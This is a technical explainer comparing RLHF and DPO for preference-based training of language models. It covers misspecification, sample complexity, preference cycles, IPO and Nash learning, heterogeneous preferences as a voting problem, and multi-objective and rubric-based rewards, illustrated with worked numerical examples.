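In the first three-response example, DPO left the policy unchanged. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can also make a policy worse than it was before training. The paper uses the same one-parameter policy, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for the three responses. The reference policy gives each response a third of the time, so its expected reward is $(1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1$.

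Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. Their rewards differ by 1, so DPO's loss is lowest when the implicit rewards also differ by 1. That difference is $\beta\theta$, and with $\beta = 1$ the policy moves to $\theta$ near 1. The expected reward is then

$$\frac{1 \cdot e + 2 \cdot e^{-1} + 0 \cdot 1}{e + e^{-1} + 1} = \frac{2.718 + 0.736}{4.086} \approx 0.85$$

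The policy correctly learned that the first response is better than the third. But its single parameter can't raise the probability of the first response without lowering that of the second, and the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9%.

RLHF with the true reward goes the other way. At $\theta = -1$ the expected reward is

$$\frac{1 \cdot e^{-1} + 2 \cdot e + 0 \cdot 1}{e^{-1} + e + 1} = \frac{0.368 + 5.437}{4.086} \approx 1.42$$

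and the penalty is 0.27, which leaves a value of 1.15. The values at $\theta = -0.5$ and $\theta = -1.5$ are 1.12 and 1.13, so the optimum is close to −1.

DPO's result depends on which pairs people happened to compare, even though every comparison comes from the same true reward:

| Training, with $\beta = 1$ | $\theta$ | Expected reward | Value after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
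| DPO, mostly first against third | 1 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, mostly first against second | −0.5 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, mostly second against third | −2 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO as a projection. Among the implicit rewards the policy can express, DPO picks the one whose predicted choices are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. Different weights lead to different policies unless the policy can express the true reward. They prove the reversal for large $\beta$, where the policy moves only slightly, but the same effect is easier to see at $\beta = 1$.

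RLHF avoids this failure only because its reward model can give each response its own score. A reward model restricted to scores of the form $(\phi, -\phi, 0)$ would learn $\phi = 1$ from the same unbalanced comparisons, and RLHF would also end at $\theta = 1$. Even an unrestricted reward model needs enough of the rarer comparisons to score the second response correctly. More data of the same kind wouldn't prevent the failure, because the example already assumes unlimited comparisons. The failure also doesn't come from responses missing from the data, unlike the failure in a three-action example from Xu and colleagues.

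### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives DPO some of the freedom that a separate reward model has. It adds a trainable correction $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset, so the loss for one comparison becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) + \delta_w - \beta \log \rho(y_l) - \delta_l\big)$$

Without limits, the corrections could account for all the choices and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only corrections that, to a first approximation, would leave RLHF's policy unchanged if added to the reward. Such corrections exist because a limited policy can't respond to every difference between rewards, so RLHF turns many different rewards into the same policy. The corrections qualify if the average of $\delta$ times the gradient of $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ is zero. AuxDPO can meet this condition exactly when there are few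 trainable parameters. For large models, it uses a penalty to enforce the condition approximately within each batch.

In the three-response example, the constraint makes the corrections for the first and second responses equal and leaves the third free. The corrected scores are therefore $(\beta\theta + a,\; -\beta\theta + a,\; b)$. To match the true rewards, the first two must differ by $1 - 2 = -1$, so $2\beta\theta = -1$. With $\beta = 1$, this gives $\theta = -0.5$ and an expected reward of 1.20 for any mix of comparisons that links all three responses. RLHF's optimum is near $\theta = -1$, so AuxDPO moves $\theta$ in the right direction but only about half as far. As $\beta$ grows, the approximation becomes accurate and both answers approach $-1/(2\beta)$.

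Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against DPO, IPO and DPOP, another DPO variant. One set of tests measured ranking accuracy, which is how often the model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. After the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, its ranking accuracy on a different benchmark, RewardBench 2, rose by 32% with AuxDPO and 14% with DPO. The smallest model's accuracy rose by 18% with AuxDPO and fell by 8% with DPO. AuxDPO came first in nearly all the ranking tests, though IPO beat it in one.

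Another test scored Llama 3.1 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and chemistry. The model got 25% right before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it got 27% right with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO. The gap was smaller after training on MMLU-Pro questions themselves, with 47% for DPO and 52% for AuxDPO. These tests show that AuxDPO improves on DPO, but none included RLHF, so they don't measure how much of the difference between DPO and RLHF it removes.

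### Limited data and the harder target

Real datasets are finite, and even networks that could express the right answer may not find it. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derive how the error of each method falls with the number of comparisons $n$. Their reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features, and their policy's log-probabilities are a weighted sum of $d_P$ features, up to normalisation. Without constants and logarithms, the gaps in expected reward that come from limited data are

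$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves RLHF's error and cuts DPO's to a quarter, so at a fixed $\beta$ DPO does better when data is plentiful. But a fixed $\beta$ also keeps the policy below the highest expected reward, by an amount that more data doesn't reduce. RLHF can shrink this gap by lowering $\beta$ towards zero without increasing its error from limited data, whereas DPO's error grows because it has $\beta$ in its denominator. The best compromise for DPO is a $\beta$ proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes its error proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ as well. Both methods then improve at the same rate as data increases, and the one with fewer parameters to learn has the advantage.

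Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better when there are fewer comparisons than parameters, as is usual for large language models. Their formulas are weak evidence for this. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, and both formulas exceed 1 in this case, ignoring constants, so they hardly constrain the error. Their result for a reward the model cannot represent is clearer and agrees with Shi and colleagues. RLHF then keeps a constant extra error however much data it gets, while DPO can reduce its extra error by lowering $\beta$ as the data grows.

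A policy and a reward model of the same size don't have equally hard jobs. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy chooses one token at a time, so its probability for an early token has to reflect everything that could follow. Shi and colleagues write the best policy token by token as

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; e^{\,q^*(y_t)/\beta}$$

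where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens so far. For the last token, $q^*$ is the reward of the whole response. For an earlier token, it is a kind of average of the final rewards over all the ways in which the reference policy might continue, namely $\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r^*/\beta}\big]$.

Suppose $\beta = 1$, and the reference policy continues an opening into a good response (reward 2) 10% of the time and a bad one (reward 0) otherwise. Then $q^* = \log(0.9 + 0.1 \times e^2) \approx 0.49$. If the reference policy succeeded half the time, $q^*$ would be about 1.43. The policy's target therefore depends on how the reference policy continues the opening as well as on the reward. The reward model's target is the same in both cases, 2 for good responses and 0 for bad ones.

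This mixing can destroy a simple structure in the reward. Shi and colleagues construct a task with responses of two tokens, in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. People's tastes may well be like this, with a few things that matter and many that don't. They cite a measurement in which an effective reward model used only 4.2% to 7.5% of the available features. But the policy's target for the first token also includes the average over second tokens, which can depend on all $d$ features. The squared error in the learned reward then scales as

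$$\text{reward model: } \frac{k \log d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n}$$

With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, $k \log d$ is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constant factors.

Achieving the smaller error requires limiting the reward model to $k$ features and finding the best set of them, which is computationally hard. Shi and colleagues can guarantee only an error of $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ for a practical substitute. Their proof that DPO can't beat $d/n$ applies only with at least about $d^2$ comparisons, and with that many the practical method's guarantee is no better than DPO's. So the proof shows that a reward can be much easier to learn than a policy, but not that ordinary reward-model training benefits from this.

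The two methods may produce different models when preference data is limited. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large separately as a reward model and with DPO, using 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. The reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the data shrank, both for labels of which answer was better and for labels of which was safer.

### Is judging easier than producing?

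RLHF's policy also has to encode future values by the end of training, but it learns them from its own samples, which need no new human labels. Swamy and colleagues point out that it is puzzling why using a reward model helps, since all its information about people's preferences comes from the original comparisons. Samples from the policy add none, so going through a reward model can only lose information.

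One experiment compared offline and online training by fine-tuning Pythia models, which are open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. Both versions used DPO's loss, to rule out differences between PPO and DPO as algorithms. The offline version trained directly on human comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the model being trained, scored them with a reward model fitted to the same comparisons, and ran DPO on the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the online version's summaries to be better, although both versions had the same starting model, human data and number of training steps. A round of online training also improved a model that had already been trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

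The set-up counts against several explanations of the gap:

- **Fresh samples are valuable in themselves.** The reward model's labels on them contain no new information about people's preferences.
- **Offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference policy.** Both versions used the same form of regularisation, and the gap remained.
- **Extra samples make the optimum easier to find.** Adding fresh samples on more prompts, for nearly three times as much training data, barely raised the win rate.
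- **Reward models make better use of varied data.** Online training still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons came from a single model.

Swamy and colleagues claim only that none of these is the whole explanation, so any of them may still contribute. Their data also fit the suggestion that reward models generalise better to new responses, but this doesn't explain why they would. Reward models predicted held-out human choices better than policies trained on the same comparisons, and they were also better at picking the best of several new summaries.

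Their own explanation is that judging an output can be simpler than producing it. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy that produces the route has to choose the right direction at every junction. If the rule for judging is simple, and neural networks learn simple rules from less data, a few comparisons may be enough to train a good reward model. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than the policies available to DPO. The equivalence theorem does not rule this out, because two networks that can express the same functions may still need different amounts of data to learn the right one.

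In experiments on summarisation, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. This is what we would expect if judging summaries is fairly simple.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) gives a similar idea a mathematical guarantee. It assumes that people's choices directly reflect an ideal language model's probabilities, and bounds how far each method ends up from that model. All the bounds shrink in proportion to $1/n$. For a method close to DPO, the bound multiplies the policy class's complexity by a factor that measures how poorly the compared responses cover the ideal model's responses. For a method close to RLHF, that factor multiplies only the reward class's complexity, because the policy learns from its own samples. RLHF's bound is therefore smaller if rewards are simpler than policies. However, that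 simplicity is an assumption here too, and a smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller error.

Other researchers find the same gap. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that DPO's implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicit reward model, in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that implicit rewards tend to generalise worse, especially on unfamiliar data, but present evidence against the idea that the difficulty of producing outputs is the cause. They note that the two kinds of reward model can share the same data, loss and starting network, and differ only in how they compute the score. If Swamy and colleagues are right about the cause, a separate reward model should help little on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as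 writing it, but if the cause is how the score is computed, it could help on those tasks too.

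## Can either method learn complex preferences?

The equivalence results assume that one true reward produced all the comparisons. Real preferences can be more complicated. A group's choices can form a cycle, people can want different things, and a developer can have several conflicting goals. RLHF and DPO are both limited in handling such preferences because they fit a single Bradley-Terry score per response, explicitly in RLHF and implicitly in DPO, to everyone's pooled comparisons.

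### Cycles

A group's preferences can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example with three raters, who rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

If every pair comes up equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. A's wins over B push its score up, and its losses to C push it down by the same amount. The fitted model then predicts a 50% chance of either response being preferred in every pair, so both methods leave the reference policy unchanged. If some pairs come up more often than others, the scores can differ, but any ranking they produce gets at least one pair wrong.

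How much this matters depends on the reference policy. If it gives each response a third of the time, leaving it unchanged is a good result, because no response beats that mixture more than half the time. If it gives A 80% of the time and the others 10% each, a policy that always answers C would beat it in 62% of comparisons, but the equal scores don't reflect this. A policy that always answers C would in turn lose to one that always answers B. No single response is best in a cycle, so training the policy to give the best response isn't a well-defined goal.

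*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that a reward model can reproduce a group's majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. It also proves that, with at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle approaches 100% very quickly as the number of responses grows. The second result assumes that each labeller's ranking is random, under a model that generalises the case where all rankings are equally likely. This is a strong assumption, because labellers who judge answers to a factual question have much more in common than the model assumes. The theorem also doesn't measure how much a cycle matters, and a cycle among three nearly identical answers does little harm.

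### IPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption

Identity preference optimisation, or IPO, is one reply to the limits of the Bradley-Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from an objective written in terms of choice probabilities instead of rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

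Here $\mu$ is the fixed policy that supplies the comparison response $y'$, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$, and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimal policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. IPO sets $\Psi(q) = q$, so it maximises the probability that the policy's response is preferred to one from $\mu$.

The difference shows up when people nearly always agree. Raising a response's win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 2.40. Under IPO, these improvements count as 0.10 and 0.09. If one response wins every recorded comparison, the log-odds are infinite, and DPO's loss keeps falling as the loser's probability goes to zero, whatever the intended strength of the KL penalty. This happens easily with little data, since a response that 80% of people prefer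 has a 51% chance of winning three comparisons out of three.

IPO's loss for one comparison is

$$\Big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

IPO's loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by one half, and it rises again if the gap widens further. With two responses, equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$, IPO gives a response that always wins a probability of 62%, whereas DPO would push it towards 100%. Both methods train directly on stored comparisons, so an IPO run costs about the same as a DPO run.

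IPO fixes a problem with near-certain preferences, but it doesn't represent the cycle either. It values each response by its average win rate against the fixed opponent, which is again a single number. If the opponent gives A, B and C equally often, all three win half the time and training doesn't change the policy.

### Nash learning

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, change what the learned model judges. Their preference model reads two responses together and outputs the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. It can therefore store 67% for each pair in the cycle. The policy's objective is

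$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. The solution is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. This is a Nash equilibrium, a point in a game at which no player gains by changing strategy. In the cycle, the solution gives each response a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors.

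A small change in the population can affect a policy trained on a reward much more than it affects the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people whose pooled choices form the same cycle when the types are equally common. If one type is slightly rarer, at 30.3% against 34.8% for each of the others, the equilibrium moves to 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3%. A reward model then scores one response slightly higher, and a policy that only maximises the score always gives that response. If the same type is instead slightly more common than the others, the policy switches completely to another response. A KL penalty makes the switch much less abrupt, because the learned scores differ by only about 0.03.

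Finding the equilibrium takes some care. If the policy trains only to beat its current self, it can go round in circles: a policy that mostly answers A learns to answer C, then B, then A again. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead trains against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, which damps the movement, and they prove that it converges to the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty. For a language model, one step goes like this:

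1. The current policy writes one response to a prompt, and the blended opponent writes another.
2. The preference model estimates the chance that the policy's response wins.
3. That chance minus one half, less a KL penalty, serves as the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning update.

Nash learning thus doesn't fit neatly into either family. It doesn't score single responses, but it keeps a separate learned model and trains on fresh outputs, as RLHF does. It also takes more compute than RLHF with one sample per prompt, because an opponent model has to generate a second response and the preference model has to process both. The compute needed grows quickly when many responses are compared. Scoring 64 responses takes 64 passes through a reward model, but there are 2,016 pairs to compare.

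A model can avoid processing every pair of responses by giving each response a short vector and computing preferences from the vectors. For example, responses A, B and C could be three arrows on a clock face, 120 degrees apart, where each arrow beats any other within the half-turn clockwise of it. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, but no fourth arrow can beat all three, because the three never fit within one half-turn. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that longer vectors ease this problem, but that for any fixed length there is some cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by a single response. The paper adds an ordinary reward to the vector score, so that a clearly better response can win on reward while the vectors represent the cycle. This raised a 2-billion-parameter model's score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23%. The gain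 is small, and the direct tests of cycles used synthetic data.

The evidence that Nash learning gives better language models is also limited. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had a larger language model, PaLM 2, judge the results. The best Nash-MD model beat the RLHF model in 60% of comparisons, and plain self-play beat it in 49%. A model trained only to beat the fixed starting policy, which is the kind of objective IPO has, beat the RLHF model in 15%. It was the weakest of the trained models even at beating the starting policy, so its settings may have been poor. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods thoroughly, and they say the comparison doesn't establish which method is better, since the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

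### How common are cycles?

Individual people's preferences seem mostly consistent. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 69 of 76 participants made no circular choices when comparing ways to divide a budget. That task has little to do with judging text, but more relevant data are scarce. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that no curated dataset of intransitive (circular) human preferences exists.

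A group's preferences could still form cycles even if each member's are consistent. *TASTE* (2026) tested for this by having professional designers rank AI-generated graphics on nine criteria. Random rankings would produce a cycle in 21.1% of cases, and factions with opposed tastes should raise that rate. The observed rates were at or below that level on all nine criteria and significantly below it on four, which fits a weak order shared by the designers with a lot of individual noise. This is evidence against factions among designers, though graphics are a narrow test.

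Language models, which now supply many of the labels for preference training, do show cycles in their preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested models' choices in moral dilemmas and other tasks, and found more cycles than chance errors could explain for every model and dataset. One open model, gpt-oss-20b, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

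This may become less of a problem as models improve. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found fewer cycles in the more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of the effect comes from weaker models favouring options in a particular position. Leaving out the models with the strongest position bias changed the correlation to −0.60.

On this evidence, a score can't express cycles, but they probably cause little trouble in practice. Stable disagreement between people is easier to find. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined examples from two preference datasets where annotators disagreed. Much of the disagreement was about things on which reasonable people differ: the length and format of an answer, personal taste in creative requests, and whether and how to refuse.

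### When people want different things

Suppose 70% of users prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit, and the other 30% prefer B by 3 units. On average B is better, by $0.3 \times 3 - 0.7 \times 1 = 0.2$. If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the share of comparisons that A wins is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-3) \approx 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.047 \approx 0.526$$

so the pooled data favour A. The minority cares three times as much, but a choice between two answers barely registers that. A person with a 1-unit preference picks the favourite 73% of the time and a person with a 3-unit preference picks it 95% of the time, which is only about twice as far above one half.

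RLHF's reward model fits a score gap of 0.10 in favour of A, and DPO fits the same gap as an implicit reward. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, both policies give A about 74% of the time, while a policy optimised for average utility would give it about 12% of the time. IPO and Nash learning don't help, since they also use only the fact that A wins 52.6% of comparisons.

More comparisons would not help either. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.10 units would produce the same 52.6%, and A is the better answer for that population. No method can distinguish the two populations using only anonymous choices between A and B.

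Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's labels but isn't among the model's inputs. Examples include who gave the label and which instruction they had, as when a dataset mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They illustrate the danger with a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of these customers would prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but hurts poorer students a great deal.

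### RLHF as a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context and all pairs equally likely to be compared, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives, which voting theorists call the Borda count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's implicit reward ranks responses in the same order, and that IPO uses the Borda count directly as its objective.

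The Borda count can fail to choose the option that a majority likes best. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. With one point for each pairwise win, red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red comes first, although three of the five people rank blue first. Nash learning would choose blue, because a majority prefers it to each of the other colours.

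Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the three people who like blue best pretended to prefer green to red, red would drop to 5 points and blue would win with 6. An annotator who wants to influence a chatbot could do the same by marking down a popular answer that competes with their favourite.

Shirali and colleagues add two problems. The ranking depends on which alternatives happen to be in the data, even with unlimited comparisons. Their example has two equally common types of user and three responses:

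| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average. DPO ranks it above response 1 if response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but below response 1 if that share is 4%. Responses 1 and 2 are nearly tied when compared directly, so a few more comparisons with response 3 are enough to reverse their order.

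The other problem is that DPO can rank a mediocre response first. Suppose a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium. Short and long summaries have the higher average reward, but DPO ranks medium first because it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons. Because that margin is tiny, a KL penalty would keep the policy from moving far towards medium summaries. The example therefore proves that DPO can rank responses in the wrong order, but it doesn't show that this does much harm.

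Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They treated the four answers, from "very likely" to "not at all likely", as competing responses, and estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and others. The answer with the highest Borda count was only the second or third choice of each group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative also changed the Borda winner. Real opinions can therefore make the two rankings disagree, but the researchers picked this question for the illustration, and people weren't comparing a chatbot's responses.

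### What it takes to serve the average user

Recording who gave each label makes it possible to do better. In the example with the 70% and 30% groups, suppose each person compares A and B twice. They would choose A both times in 37% of cases, against 28% if everyone shared the same small preference for A. Repeated answers from one person therefore give information about disagreement that pooled answers don't. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons by the same annotator to make an approximate correction to DPO, without knowing which type the annotator belongs to. More detailed labels may also help. Raheja and Pochhi report that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses rather than single comparisons.

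The two families differ when developers have still more information, with every type of user labelling every pair. A developer can then fit a separate reward model for each type, average the scores, and train the policy on the average. In the 70/30 example, the two reward models learn gaps of 1 and −3. Their weighted average is −0.2, so the policy correctly favours B.

DPO has no such step. Its derivation holds only if the reward gap between two responses determines how people choose between them. When user types have different preferences, the policy's log-ratios can represent only the average gap, and an average gap of −0.2 is compatible with many different patterns of choice. Shirali and colleagues construct a direct loss that still finds the right policy given enough data, but it learns only from pairs on which all types agree, and these become rarer as the number of types grows. They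 prove that no direct loss can use the other pairs and still be guaranteed to find the right policy.

This is probably the clearest theoretical advantage of an explicit reward for complex preferences, but it requires knowing or inferring the types, collecting labels from each, and training and storing several reward models. Standard RLHF lacks this advantage because it pools everyone's labels, as DPO does.

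### How bad can pooling get?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far an alignment method can fall short in the worst case. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

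The bounds depend on how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. Write $s$ for this sharpness (Gölz and colleagues call it $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient), so that a user picks $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(s\,(u(y) - u(y'))\big)$. For large $s$ and unlimited data, the bounds are roughly these:

| Method | No limit on moving from the reference policy | With a KL limit |
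|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | $s/2$ | $s/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At least $s$, at most a multiple of $s^2$ | At least exponential in $s$ |
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least $s/2$ | At least $s/2$ |

The 70/30 example gives a feel for the numbers. Rescaled so that the largest preference is 1, it has $s = 3$, and the average utilities are 0.23 for A and 0.30 for B. Choosing A therefore has a distortion of 1.29. The exact lower bound for any method is

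$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-s}}{1 - e^{-s}}$$

or about 1.66 at $s = 3$, so there are worse populations than this one. Nash learning can't escape that bound, but it achieves the best possible guarantee for large $s$, whichever pairs people compare.

RLHF and DPO do much worse in theory once a KL limit applies. The policy then has to spread its probability over several responses according to their scores, so errors in the size of the gaps between scores matter, whereas without the limit only the identity of the top-scoring response does. If the two responses in a pair are sampled in a correlated way, so that some responses are paired unusually often, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound, even at a fixed $s$. RLHF and DPO share a row because Gölz and colleagues assume a policy that can take any form, which makes the two methods equivalent.

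These guarantees are for the least favourable population, so we can infer little from them about a typical one. They are still a reason to prefer Nash learning, even if cycles are rare. But high average utility can still leave minorities unprotected. Liu, Long and colleagues show that, without a KL penalty, Nash learning mixes several responses only when no response beats every other by majority. In the 70/30 example, A beats its only rival, so Nash learning would always give A.

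### Several goals at once

Developers usually want a model to be both helpful and safe, and the two goals can conflict. If developers pool the comparisons made for each goal, the goal becomes hidden context and the Borda count determines the trade-off without anyone having chosen it. Keeping the goals separate lets developers choose the trade-off themselves.

The simplest way to combine several goals is to train one reward model per goal and add the scores with weights, as in $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$. The weights can be changed later without new labels, but each change requires another reinforcement learning run. The weights also have no natural scale, because a one-unit gap in helpfulness and a one-unit gap in safety need not matter equally.

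Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023, replaces the fixed weight with a limit on harm. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold. The policy trains on $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is the reward and $c$ is the cost. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the threshold and lowers it when the average cost is below. The developer sets the acceptable level of harm instead of guessing how heavily to weight it.

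A threshold needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone can't provide, so Safe RLHF also has labellers mark each response as safe or unsafe. Even then, a limit on average cost can allow some harmful answers. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a careful answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. A policy that gives the harmful answer a third of the time and the careful answer otherwise has an average cost of zero, so it meets the limit. Its average reward is 2.33, higher than the 2 it would get by always giving the careful answer.

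DPO can handle several goals too, as *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) shows with multi-objective DPO. The best policy for the weighted sum satisfies $\beta \log \rho(y) = w_1 r_1(y) + w_2 r_2(y)$, apart from a constant for each prompt. Solving for $r_1$ and putting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss for comparisons made on the first goal:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{w_1}\big[\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) - w_2\,\big(r_2(y_w) - r_2(y_l)\big)\big]\Big)$$

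Suppose the helpfulness labels imply that one answer's reward is 2 higher than another's, but its safety score is 1 lower. With both weights at one half, the policy's implicit reward for that answer ends up $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ higher. Training remains as simple as DPO and needs no reinforcement learning. But $r_2$ in the formula is an explicit reward, so the method still needs a reward model for every goal except one, which means four models for five goals.

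Separately trained DPO policies can also be combined afterwards. If one policy has learned helpfulness and another safety, from the same reference policy and with the same $\beta$, multiplying the reference probabilities by $\rho_1^{w_1} \rho_2^{w_2}$ and rescaling gives the best policy for the weighted sum of the two rewards. Here $\rho_i$ is policy $i$'s probability for a response divided by the reference policy's. The result is exact for whole responses, but language models choose one token at a time, and applying the formula to each token is only an approximation. It also requires running three networks for every token.

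Explicit rewards are easier to combine and constrain than implicit ones, though both can be done with either. Explicit rewards are also easier to inspect. Before training the policy, a developer can score any set of responses for safety and look at the cases where that score conflicts with helpfulness. DPO's implicit reward can also score responses, but only after the policy has been trained, and it gives a single overall score rather than separate scores for safety and helpfulness.

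A single score per goal can still hide disagreement within that goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by having the reward model output a range of plausible scores for each response. They tested it on a dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons without labelling which is which. The range was wider for responses where the two goals conflict, such as detailed answers to harmful requests. Ranking responses by the low end of the range made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. DPO has no separate reward model that a developer could modify this way.

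### Rubric-based rewards

In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly trained models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. For a medical question, the criteria might include naming the likely cause, mentioning a dangerous interaction, and advising when to see a doctor. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the results. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer. They also make trade-offs visible, because a developer can read the criteria, change a weight, or make one criterion mandatory so that good style can't compensate for failing it.

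In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) give some idea of how much of people's taste a short list of qualities can capture, although they used their rubric for evaluation and not for training. They scored long answers to questions on nine qualities, including completeness, factuality and conciseness, and fitted a linear model to about 5,000 human comparisons. The model predicted people's choices about as well as leading language models did when asked to judge directly. Coherence and completeness counted most. Relevance and grammar got negative weights, perhaps because competing answers hardly differed on them. Using those weights as a reward would reward the policy for writing less relevant answers, but a developer could at least see and correct the mistake, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network.

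A rubric that combines its criteria in a weighted sum still has the limits of a single score. It puts all responses in one order, so it can't represent cyclic preferences, and two groups who disagree about length need different weights. Writing a separate rubric for each prompt or group of users can turn some hidden context into an explicit input. The rubric's author then decides whose preferences count, whereas with pooled comparisons that depends on the mix of annotators.

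## What happens when a reward model generalises badly?

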